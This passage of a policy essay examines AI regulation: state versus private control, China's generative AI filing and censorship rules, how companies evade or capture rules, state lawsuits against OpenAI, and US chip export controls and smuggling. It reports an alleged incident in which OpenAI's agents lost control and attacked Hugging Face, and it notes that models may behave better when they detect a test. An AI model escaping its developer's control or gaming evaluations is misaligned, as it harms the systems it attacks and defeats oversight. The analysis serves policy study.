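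Ben Thompson, who writes the technology and business newsletter Stratechery, doubts that private control of AI can last. In *Anthropic and Alignment*, he takes up Amodei's comparison of selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson argues that if a private company had developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the US military, the government would have an incentive to destroy it. If AI becomes as powerful as Amodei expects, its developers will be building a power base that could rival the military. He concludes that Anthropic must leave decisions about the use of its models to Congress and the president, or expect the government to destroy the company or remove Amodei.

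The economist Noah Smith supports Thompson in the Noahpinion post *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* He argues that a state cannot make laws or protect its citizens unless it has a monopoly on force. If only a few companies controlled superintelligent AI, their leaders would in effect be warlords, and elected governments would be subordinate to them.

Patel replies to Thompson that AI resembles industrialisation more than a nuclear bomb, because it has thousands of uses throughout the economy. Industrialisation made aerial bombing and chemical weapons possible, but free societies restricted those weapons rather than letting the government requisition any factory it liked. He also points out that several companies can build frontier models, so the military could have bought from one of Anthropic's competitors. If only one organisation could build decisive weapons, he would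 agree that it should not be a private company.

The comparison with industrialisation supports some role for government, though a narrower one than Thompson expects. Industrial countries also came to regulate the factories themselves, and Congress passed the Defense Production Act to keep steel mills and ammunition factories running during the Korean War. The point about competition currently holds for models, but much less for the chips they run on, because Nvidia and TSMC dominate their markets.

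Competition also does not protect citizens from a hostile government. Patel expects many companies to match today's best models within 12 months, so a government that wants to spy on its citizens will eventually find a willing supplier. He concludes that a company's refusal to help is not enough and that laws must restrict the government.

Wiblin accepts that Thompson may be right about how powerful states behave, but objects that predicting the behaviour does not justify it. He also doubts that fear of private power explains what the Pentagon did. A government with that fear would presumably have proposed laws for the whole industry rather than punished one company over a contract.

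If Thompson's prediction is right, it weakens the case against regulation. A state that will not tolerate private control of decisive technology will take control of it with or without an AI law, and a law could at least set conditions for doing so. Thompson wants new laws and stronger oversight to deal with AI surveillance. Gruber (2026) replied that Congress, which would have to pass such laws, had taken no part in the dispute.

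### China's rules as a test

China's rules for generative AI show what officials can do with a law written specifically for AI when few independent institutions restrain them. The rules can also be used to test Patel's third premise, because the powers they grant have changed in practice since the government introduced them.

The process began as registration in March 2022, when companies whose recommendation algorithms could influence public opinion had to start filing details with the Chinese government within ten working days of offering the service. The central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) then required a security assessment and an algorithm filing from any generative AI service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The measures do not define that phrase. They exempt organisations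 that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public.

Officials then added a second, much harder filing for generative models. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a pseudonymous account based partly on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024, describes how it worked. A company submitted:

- a report on its own security assessment
- its service agreement with users
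- its rules for labelling training data
- a list of blocked keywords
- a set of test questions

The company also gave the provincial internet regulator test accounts so that officials could try the model before release. If they disliked its answers, the company retrained it and tried again. Technically nobody failed, but a company could repeat this cycle for a long time. One lawyer said that under this system practice came first and formal law might follow. In 2026, lawyers at a Chinese firm confirmed that generative products still needed both filings (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026, in *Cybersecurity 2026*).

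Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to licensing. Bit Wise quotes Angela Zhang, who reported that many firms only had to register their assessments. It also quotes Matt Sheehan, who found that regulators withheld acceptance until a model satisfied them. The interviews fit Sheehan's description better. Companies have still released many products under the system. By the end of February 2026, 796 services had completed the filing, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* (2026). The government does not publish how many applicants gave up.

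The content duties impose political censorship as written. Article 4 of the measures requires providers to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and prohibits content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. It also prohibits discrimination and violations of privacy. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, retrain the model and report the matter to the authorities. It must also report users who break the law. Officials can inspect a provider's training data and algorithms, and in serious cases can order it to suspend the service.

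A national standard that took effect in November 2025 sets tests for these duties. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025) lists 31 risks. Eight concern socialist values, nine discrimination, five commercial violations, seven other people's rights, and two inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine. None specifically covers biological weapons or loss of human control.

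It suggests detailed methods for testing models. A company should keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords, including at least 200 for each risk to socialist values, and update it every week. The model should refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of forbidden questions, but no more than 5 per cent of a second sample, which covers subjects such as China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". The model therefore has to discuss these subjects within the content rules, and would fail if it avoided politics altogether.

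Chinese models censor political answers. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), asked models from China and elsewhere 145 political questions. The Chinese models refused 30 to 60 per cent of the questions and the Western models at most 3 per cent, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. The Chinese models also gave shorter and less accurate answers. The gap narrowed on less sensitive questions, so differences in technology or markets cannot fully explain it.

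An AI model's refusal to criticise a leader does not by itself prove that a law caused the refusal. *US AI Models Exhibit Censorship and Bias on Authoritarian Topics* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, describes research in which leading American models often refused to criticise authoritarian leaders such as Xi Jinping but readily criticised democratic ones. The likely causes include training data and the developers' own safety measures. But the evidence for government influence is much stronger in China, where official rules specify which political content companies must block.

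The rules also serve ordinary safety aims. Under the standard, companies should check models for hidden backdoors and protect children and personal data. New rules on AI companions, in force since July 2026, strengthen protections for minors, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026).

Work on catastrophic risks has advanced mostly outside the filing process. A Chinese government framework from September 2025 discusses loss of control and the danger that terrorists will use AI to learn about weapons, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). In February 2026 a state-backed think tank added tests for deception and loss of control to its safety benchmark, as AI Safety in China reported. But the Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that regulators still focused mainly on information security and content.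 *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* reports that no leading Chinese developer had published a safety policy, and that DeepSeek released the weights of its V3.2 model without documented safety testing. A mandatory review before release had evidently not made developers show they had tested for the worst dangers.

The Chinese case therefore supports part of the third premise. Officials turned a registration system into something close to a veto, which is the kind of expansion Patel fears. But the rules openly required censorship from the start, so officials did not have to misread a safety law to censor political speech.

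Loesel warns that the United States could follow the same path. An official might first ask a developer to show that its model will not help build cyberweapons, and later ask why the model's answers contradict federal policy. We cannot judge from China how likely this is in a country with independent courts and elections, because China's government censored the internet long before it regulated chatbots. OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 showed that voluntary testing, the alternative Loesel prefers, was also less safe than it looked.

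### Counting only the harm a rule adds

Let h be the probability that the government is hostile, B the benefit the rule brings under a good government, and A the harm it adds under a hostile one. The rule's expected benefit exceeds its expected harm if (1 − h)B > hA, or equivalently, if h < B/(A + B).

The result depends heavily on what A includes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that h is 30 per cent and B is 10. A hostile government could do 30 units of harm with powers it already has, such as export controls and procurement law, and 40 units if it also had the new rule. The rule adds 10 units, so A should be 10. The expected harm is then 3, less than the expected benefit of 7, so the rule is worth adopting. Setting A at 40 would raise the expected harm to 12 and lead to rejecting the rule, but that would not prevent the 30 units of harm the government could do anyway.

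The benefit should likewise include only what the rule adds, because a good government can also use existing powers, for instance to halt the release of a dangerous model. If those powers would already secure 6 of the 10 units of benefit, B is only 4, and the rule narrowly fails. The rule could still be worthwhile if it also restricted the old powers, for example by making officials follow its published criteria before they restrict any model. In the last row of the table, this reduces the harm a hostile government can do from 30 units to 25, so A is negative.

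| What the calculation counts (illustrative numbers, h = 30 per cent) | B | A | Expected benefit minus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All harm under a hostile government | 10 | 40 | 7 − 12 = −5 |
| Only the harm the rule adds | 10 | 10 | 7 − 3 = +4 |
| Only the harm and the benefit the rule adds | 4 | 10 | 2.8 − 3 = −0.2 |
| The same, but the rule also restricts old powers | 4 | −5 | 2.8 + 1.5 = +4.3 |

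A law that only creates a new regulator will not produce the result in the last row. Officials could still use export controls whenever the new procedure was inconvenient, so a hostile government would have both sets of powers. Defenders of regulation who argue that a statute would narrow officials' discretion need to show that it would also limit their existing powers.

The value of h also depends on how long the harm would last. Suppose each new government has a 10 per cent chance of being hostile, independently of the others. If the damage ends when that government leaves office, 10 per cent is the right figure for each term. If a hostile government could use its control of AI to stay in power, the chance that at least one of the next five governments is hostile matters more, and it is about 41 per cent. So at the same level of risk, it can be worth having a rule that lets officials delay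 a product but not one that lets them control every model's answers to voters.

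## Companies that evade AI rules or shape them

A rule that officials cannot abuse may still fail if the companies it binds are hostile. A company can break the rule in secret, or satisfy its wording while defeating its purpose. It can also influence what lawmakers write before the rule is passed.

### What a fine can deter

Besides the fine and the chance of getting caught, a purely calculating company considers what a scandal would do to its business. It complies when

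k < ρ(F + L)

Here k is the cost of complying, ρ is the chance that a regulator catches and penalises the company, F is the fine, and L is the loss from damage to its reputation, such as profit lost when customers leave. Economists have used versions of this comparison since Gary Becker's 1968 work on crime.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a safeguard costs $30 million, and that a company that skips it has a one in five chance of getting caught and losing $120 million in business from the scandal. If the fine is $50 million, the expected loss from cheating is a fifth of $170 million, or $34 million, so the company complies. If the fine is $1 million, the most that California's SB 53 allows per violation, the expected loss falls to $24.2 million, and the company cheats. Only $200,000 of that expected loss comes from the fine, and the rest comes from lost business.

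A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 53 minutes. Even if every violation were detected, a $1 million fine alone would deter only violations that save the company less than $1 million each. That may be enough to make a company publish a document or file a report on time, which cost little, but it is far too small to make a company delay a profitable model for a month.

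SB 53 holds a developer to the promises in its safety framework, some of which could be very expensive to keep. But the developer writes the framework, so a calculating company can lower the cost of compliance by promising less, and still comply in full.

Concern for reputation deters violations only if outsiders would learn of them and care. Customers cannot punish a company for something it disclosed to the state in confidence. They also have less reason to switch if they think every developer has the same problem.

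SB 53's supporters mainly wanted information, so it would be unfair to judge the law only by its fine. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the law as a way to collect evidence about AI risks while lawmakers are still unsure what to require. Under this approach, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them. Government bodies then check what they disclose, though a hostile company will try to make that as hard as possible.

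### What regulators cannot see

A company's chance of getting caught depends on what the regulator can observe, and the regulator observes least when a model is used only inside the company. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) examine how laws and proposals from 2025 deal with this practice, which they call internal deployment.

Users, researchers and journalists can find and report problems with a public AI product, but they have almost no evidence about a model used only inside the company. The internal model may be more dangerous. Developers often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which they train to comply with any request, and may let them edit the company's code, start training runs and direct other AI systems.

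Kwon and Casper argue that internal models break the usual order of enforcement. An agency normally establishes its authority over an activity, demands information about it, and then judges whether the company has complied. To establish its authority over an internal model, the agency may need to know how much compute the company used to train it, what it can do, and what the company uses it for. But the agency cannot demand those facts until it has established its authority.

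The federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced by senators in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights, but officials would first have to know which developer to ask. Its ban on deploying noncompliant models would apply only once a model left the developer's custody. A company could therefore break the law for years with an internal model, and officials might find out only if an employee told them.

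California and New York have gone further. Both require large frontier developers to send the state a confidential summary, every quarter, of the catastrophic risks from internal use. New York also makes developers register, so officials at least know whom to ask. Kwon and Casper still find several ways for an evasive company to stay out of view:

- Developers must review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines that word.
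- The company decides which changes to a model are large enough to disclose. It could assess a model in January, retrain it daily throughout February, and treat each change as too small to mention.
- Officials receive summaries without the underlying test data, and neither law gives them an independent way to check the summaries.

The European Union's rules have a similar gap. Developers must give regulators detailed reports on models they put on the market, but for models they use only internally, regulators mostly see a general description of the company's safety procedures.

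The argument about jurisdiction is strongest for obscure developers. Any official can guess that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have unreleased models, so the difficulty with the best-known companies is finding out what those models can do. Regulators can get this kind of information earlier, as they do in other industries. US nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies submit their trial plans before testing begins.

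A duty to report incidents is worth little unless companies must also monitor their models, because a company cannot report an incident it has not noticed. The California Attorney General's Office alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents running on experimental models attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

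Legal authority to demand answers may not produce them either. California served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports Attorney General Rob Bonta's allegation that the company replied to his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. If Bonta is right, the company withheld details of a loss of control that was already public. That would be a bad sign for reports on incidents that nobody outside the company has heard of.

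### Making dishonest companies stay away

A regulator that cannot tell honest companies from dishonest ones might still get the dishonest ones to exclude themselves. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) works out mathematically when this is possible. In its scheme, a provider pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a licence, which limits how much the provider can charge for its service. The limit depends on how the service performs in tests, so the regulator doesn't need to look inside the model.

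Suppose the fee is $10 million, and a provider earns $16 million from a licence if its model passes a test and nothing if it fails. A provider with a sound model has a 90 per cent chance of passing. It expects to earn $14.4 million, so it pays the fee and enters. A provider with a bad model has a 40 per cent chance of passing and expects to earn only $6.4 million, so it stays out. The regulator does not have to know which models are sound, because each provider acts on what it knows about its own model.

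Singh and colleagues prove that licences can separate the two groups perfectly only if the evidence that counts as non-compliant forms a "credal set", a closed, convex set of probability distributions. Convexity means that if two services each break the rule, any random mixture of them breaks it too. Without this condition, a company can pass by sending each request at random to one of two non-compliant models.

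A checklist can easily fail this condition. Suppose a rule allows a service to give dangerous answers to at most 10 per cent of test questions about biology and 10 per cent of those about hacking. One model gives dangerous answers to 16 per cent of the biology questions and 2 per cent of the hacking questions, and another does the reverse. Each model fails one test, but a service that picks between them at random scores 9 per cent on both and passes, though the company has improved neither model. The regulator can prevent this by requiring the two rates to add up to no more than 10 per cent, but that would also shut out an honest provider that scored 6 per cent on each.

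The scheme depends on assumptions that a hostile frontier developer could violate. The evidence must reflect how the service normally behaves, so the scheme fails if a model behaves better when it detects a test. A disaster that happens once in a million uses will probably not appear in a test of a few thousand. The penalty for a bad model is lower sales, which does not affect a company that keeps the model for its own research. The paper's experiments concern fairness and reliance on misleading patterns in data, which are easier to measure than the risk of losing control.

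### Gaming a rule that everyone can read

Companies have gamed official tests before. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency found that Volkswagen had installed software that detected emissions tests and turned pollution controls fully on only during them. AI developers have reasons to game rankings even when no law is involved. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. A company that tests many versions and publishes only the best score can make its models look better than they are.

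*When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) uses a computer simulation, with no data from real companies, to examine whether precise rules make such behaviour worse. In each run, 80 simulated firms choose among seven strategies, from doing more than the law requires to openly breaking it. They learn from their own profits and copy successful competitors. The paper compares vague rules with "computable" ones, which a machine can read and check.

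In a simulation, 36.7 per cent of firms ended up just inside the legal limit when the rules were vague. Under precise rules that never changed, the share was 41.1 per cent. Those firms could see exactly where the limit was and learned to stay close to it. Harm to consumers also rose, from 0.175 to 0.202 on the simulation's own scale.

In the simulation, updating the rules when harm rose reduced harm only slightly, from 0.202 under fixed, precise rules to 0.194, and hardly changed the share of firms near the limit. An anti-gaming design reduced harm further, to 0.177, without increasing the expected number of audits. It made audits less predictable and let the regulator act on signs of actual harm even when a firm was within the limit.

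Most of the improvement came from acting on actual harm. When He removed that feature, harm rose to 0.197, but removing the unpredictable audits raised it only to 0.179. With neither feature, increasing the number of audits by a third left harm at 0.196.

He chose the costs and harms of each strategy, and made those near the limit cheaper and more harmful than careful compliance. The results therefore show that precise rules could have this effect, but not how large it would be among AI developers. Even the anti-gaming design only brought harm back to roughly its level under vague rules.

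Published criteria can help restrain hostile officials, but a hostile developer can use them to work out how little it has to do. A regulator can reduce this conflict by publishing what it measures and the pass mark, while keeping the test questions secret and changing them often. If it instead acts on actual harm, officials' discretion is harder to limit, because someone has to decide what counts as harm. Acting at that point may also be too late for the worst risks.

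### Influence over the rules themselves

Changing a rule often costs a company less than breaking it. Regulatory capture means bending rules or their enforcement towards the regulated industry's interest and against the public's. A company that persuades officials to drop a pointless form has influenced them but not captured them, because the change doesn't go against the public's interest.

Wei and co-authors (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on AI policy. They asked what capture would look like in the United States, which companies were trying to influence policy, and how. These were the channels of influence that the experts mentioned most often:

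| Channel | What it means | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying and other direct appeals | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing researchers, for example through funding | 10 |
| Information management | Controlling what officials and the public learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Benefiting from officials' deference to prestigious people and firms | 7 |
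| Media capture | Influencing press coverage | 7 |

The experts worried mainly that regulatory capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others. In Stigler's account, by contrast, an industry seeks rules to keep out competitors. Wei and co-authors recommend more technical expertise in government and civil society, independent funding for research, and stricter transparency and ethics requirements.

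The interviews help identify which channels of influence to investigate, but they are weak evidence of how much regulatory capture there is. They show how many experts mentioned each channel, which may differ from how often companies use it or how well it works. The 17 experts may also be more suspicious of the industry than most officials are, or better informed about it, because they study the subject.

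Lawmakers weakened California's SB 53 and gave up provisions on safety and liability after the technology industry lobbied them, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) found that late amendments also narrowed the group of employees whom the law protects if they report dangers. The final text covers staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer with a different job who notices a hidden problem may have no protection. Officials rely on insiders to learn about internal models, so this change lowers the chance of catching a violation.

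People also move between the industry and the small group of experts who advise governments. By the time *Trust but Verify* came out, one of its authors had joined Anthropic, one of its advisers had joined OpenAI, and another author had joined the California office that handles reports of AI incidents. Nothing suggests that they slanted the report, and governments need advice from people who understand the technology. But a regulator may hesitate to offend a developer if its experts expect to work there soon.

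Companies can also influence regulation through the technology they build. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that tools which companies present as protecting the public can also weaken the law's hold on them. They describe two ways in which this happens:

- **Avoidance:** a company uses encryption, synthetic data or federated learning (training a model on data that stays on users' devices) and argues that privacy law no longer covers what it does.
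- **Change:** a company promotes its own safety tests, open model releases or content filters, so that officials come to rely on voluntary standards that the industry controls.

This helps explain why a hostile company might spend heavily on safety. If a developer designs the standard test for dangerous capabilities, officials may adopt it because no other is available, and the developer will have decided what counts as dangerous. But a tool that serves a company's interests can also protect people. Encryption keeps data from thieves even if the company adopted it to avoid a law. Yew and Judge conclude that officials need enough technical expertise to judge whether a tool does what its maker promises. Whether it does is a better guide than the maker's motives, which are much harder to establish.

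Accusations of capture need the same care, because a company's support for a rule does not show that the rule is bad. A developer that already has good safeguards gains from a law that forces its competitors to adopt them, and so does the public. OpenAI and Anthropic both support a comprehensive AI bill now before Congress, according to Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*. Their support is a reason to read the bill closely, but it does not settle whether the bill would help or hurt the public.

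Opponents of regulation also use the charge of regulatory capture to defeat rules they dislike. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state laws that he said were hurting start-ups. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 the month before. But most of SB 53's duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They fall on Anthropic and its largest competitors and spare start-ups, whereas a law written to protect the biggest companies would probably do the opposite.

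Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter standard of proof in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). Anyone who alleges capture should say what policy would have served the public, show that the actual policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended this shift and acted to bring it about. The narrowing of SB 53's whistleblower protections comes fairly close to this standard, though some lawmakers may have had other reasons for the change. Sacks's accusation falls well short, because he has not shown that SB 53 is worse for the public than the law California would otherwise have had.

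### State enforcement up to December 2026

California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). So far there has been little visible enforcement. In February 2026, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated California's SB 53 by breaking its own safety commitments when it released a new coding model, which OpenAI disputed (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). California does not appear to have acted publicly on the allegation or sought a penalty under SB 53 from anyone.

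States have relied on older laws instead. In January, California sent xAI a letter demanding that it stop the creation and distribution of sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material, citing the state's criminal law and its civil laws on business practices. In June, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, mainly over ChatGPT's alleged harm to its users. The suit cites the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices and public nuisance, an old doctrine against conduct that endangers the community. The ten counts also include negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation, according to the ABA Journal.

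Investigations have spread beyond those two states. New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on June 12 on behalf of a coalition of 42 states, according to Harvey (2026), in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) issued another subpoena in August over the attack on Hugging Face.

On November 16, California sued OpenAI over the same attack. Bonta alleges that the company lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it knew its models were dangerous when it tested them without proper safeguards. The title page of his complaint cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute. SB 53 could still matter, because the Unfair Competition Law forbids business practices that break other laws. But SB 53's reporting duty covers a loss of control only if it causes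 death or injury, which an attack on another company's computers may not do.

Breaking the older laws can also cost far more. The Unfair Competition Law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, but one case can involve thousands of violations. In a nuisance case, a court can make the defendant pay to remove the danger. Three paint companies agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million to settle a California nuisance case over lead paint. In the example at the start of this section, a penalty of that size would make the company comply even if it had a one in five chance of getting caught and its reputation would not suffer.

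However, these laws mostly work after something has gone wrong. California could investigate the July attack because the victim noticed it and the news became public. Bonta would have had nothing to investigate if it had been a near miss inside a company's own network. The lawsuit may also take years, and OpenAI could release many new models in that time.

"Unfair" and "nuisance" are also as vague as the terms that worry Patel. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, complained that the California suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major developer has found. The same complaint applied more strongly to the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic. Bonta made his accusations in public, and he has to prove them in court before OpenAI pays anything. A partisan grudge is unlikely because attorneys general from both parties are pursuing OpenAI. But most of them are elected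 and can win votes by suing an unpopular company.

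## Export controls against rival states

Export controls don't depend on a rival state's agreement, because they bind the seller. The US government can forbid Nvidia to ship a chip to China without a licence, and can punish Nvidia if it disobeys. State attorneys general can sue OpenAI because it is an American company, but they have no such power over a Chinese developer or the Chinese government. A treaty would bind China only if it signed and then complied.

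Export controls are well suited to a hostile target, but they still depend on trust. They work only if chipmakers, server makers, distributors and data-centre owners obey them, often in countries with little reason to help. Any of these parties may be hostile, and so may the government that decides who gets a licence.

### How the chip controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips need a licence for export to China and certain other destinations mainly by their speed. It measures speed as total processing performance, which is the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Chips above a set threshold need a licence. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that analysts still use as a unit of compute, scores about 15,800.

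BIS judges licence applications under stated policies, such as a "presumption of denial", where officials refuse unless the exporter gives them a strong reason not to, or "case-by-case" review, which leaves them more discretion. Exporters must also check who will use the chips and for what. They need a licence to sell foreign companies on the Entity List goods that others can buy freely. BIS added the Chinese technology company Huawei to the list in 2019.

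The controls also cover many goods that foreign companies make with American technology. This matters because TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most advanced chips, and ASML, in the Netherlands, is the leading maker of the lithography machines that print their circuits. Washington can therefore restrict most of the world's supply by pressuring a handful of firms.

Export controls have worked less well on things that anyone can copy. In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Academic papers and open-source software spread the knowledge anyway, and the government had largely dismantled the restrictions by 2000, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a paper on how US allies depend on American AI. A published AI model can be copied as encryption software was, unlike a chip.

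A published threshold encourages companies to design products that fall just below it. After the first controls, Nvidia sold China two slower chips, the A800 and H800, which stayed legal for about a year. Gregory Allen noted in testimony to Congress that Nvidia's disclosed sales to China exceeded $9 billion in the year to October 2023. Nvidia later designed the H20 to comply with stricter limits. China bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s, with the computing power of about 220,000 H100s, before that chip also needed a licence, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling by the research group Epoch AI. All of this was lawful. It resembles the behaviour of He's simulated firms, which settled close to a limit once they knew exactly where it was.

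### From October 2022 to November 2026

US policy has changed direction several times:

- October 2022: Commerce began to require licences for advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment going to China.
- October 2023: Commerce extended the controls to the A800 and H800. It also began to require licences for chipmaking equipment going to 21 more countries under US arms embargoes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*.
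- January 2025: The outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips and for the weights of the most advanced closed models.
- April and May 2025: The Trump administration required licences for the H20, then announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule.
- July 2025: It let H20 sales to China resume.
- January 2026: It opened the way to sales of the faster H200.
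- November 2026: It restricted chips for overseas data centres that serve Chinese-owned companies.

The diffusion rule would have sorted the world into three tiers. Eighteen close allies would have had preferential access, and countries under arms embargoes would have received almost nothing. Every country in between, "from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia", would have faced a cap equal to about 50,000 H100s for 2025 to 2027, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025). The caps were meant to stop chips from reaching China through third countries, but they also limited how much computing power friendly governments could have, and both industry and allies protested.

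The US government opened a new gap in its own controls when it announced in May 2025 that it was dropping the rule. Since 2023, Chinese companies had needed licences to obtain advanced chips, even through subsidiaries abroad, but after the announcement it was unclear whether that requirement still applied. On May 31, 2026, Commerce issued guidance that it did. A BIS spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that the bureau was only clarifying an existing rule. There was no public count of the chips that had gone to such subsidiaries during the intervening year, and the guidance did not require data centres to stop using them, as NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported.

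The H200 policy was a bigger reversal. On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that China could buy the H200 and a comparable AMD chip if the US government received a 25 per cent fee, according to the law firm Pillsbury. A rule that took effect on January 15, 2026, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case licensing under strict conditions (Morgan Lewis, *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits.

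Licensing exports does not guarantee sales, however. When the H20 became available again in 2025, Beijing restricted imports of it, possibly to protect Huawei's sales or to avoid relying on a supplier that Washington could cut off again. In April 2026, Epoch AI was still uncertain whether the looser rules had affected legal shipments.

### The rule of November 2026

Until November, a Chinese company that could not import advanced chips could often rent them in another country. On November 16, BIS announced an interim final rule to restrict this, and it took effect three days later. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get around the limits on physical shipments.

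The BIS interim final rule on remote GPU access bases the licence requirement for chip shipments on who will use the chips. It does not treat remote use itself as an export. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter anywhere in the world needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies that are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

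"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 H100s, at one data centre or across several linked ones. A Chinese company could therefore stay below the threshold by renting 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers. Splitting the chips this way would make it harder to train one large model, because the chips must exchange data constantly, but would be much less of a problem for running a finished model for customers. Data centres that already exceed the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

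The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick found a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers there would divert the chips (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. The same rule formally repealed most of the diffusion rule.

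Exporters now have to find out who owns a data centre's customers, which is harder than finding out where a shipment is going. A Chinese company can rent computing power through a local firm that it does not openly own. The restriction's effect will largely depend on whether officials punish exporters who avoid asking, since it applies only to those with "knowledge" of the prohibited use.

### Estimates of smuggling

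Nobody keeps a record of smuggled chips, so Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways, one based on chips diverted from the legal supply chain and the other on chips delivered to buyers in China. Both estimates are in H100-equivalents, a unit in which one faster chip counts as several H100s.

For the first estimate, Epoch AI collected allegations from indictments and news investigations in 2024 and 2025. The allegations covered about 157,000 chips, equivalent to about 282,000 H100s. Epoch AI then lowered the figure to account for claims that might be false and chips that might never have reached China, and raised it to account for undetected smuggling. The resulting median was 530,000 H100-equivalents.

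Reporters supplied most of the evidence for the second estimate. Selling these chips is legal inside China, so dealers advertise and will talk about their business. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (about 200 to 12,000). It then added an allowance for chips that bypass dealers, which gave a median estimate of 700,000 chips.

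Epoch AI's median estimate is that AI chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s were smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the AI compute in China. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would account for most of it.

The largest uncertainty is what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI assumed between 10 and 80 per cent, with a median of 25 per cent, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. The true amount would be ten times what investigators have found if the share is 10 per cent, but only a quarter more if it is 80 per cent. Epoch AI also averaged its two estimates, which made the combined range narrower than either separate range because their errors partly cancel. This is reasonable only if those errors are independent, but some of the same chips may be counted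 in both estimates.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had published an estimate for 2024 alone. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Together they implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called the data "patchy and likely unreliable". A model based on news reports gave its main estimate, which Epoch AI compared with its own:

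| Smuggled in 2024 | CNAS median (90 per cent range) | Epoch AI median (90 per cent range) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) |
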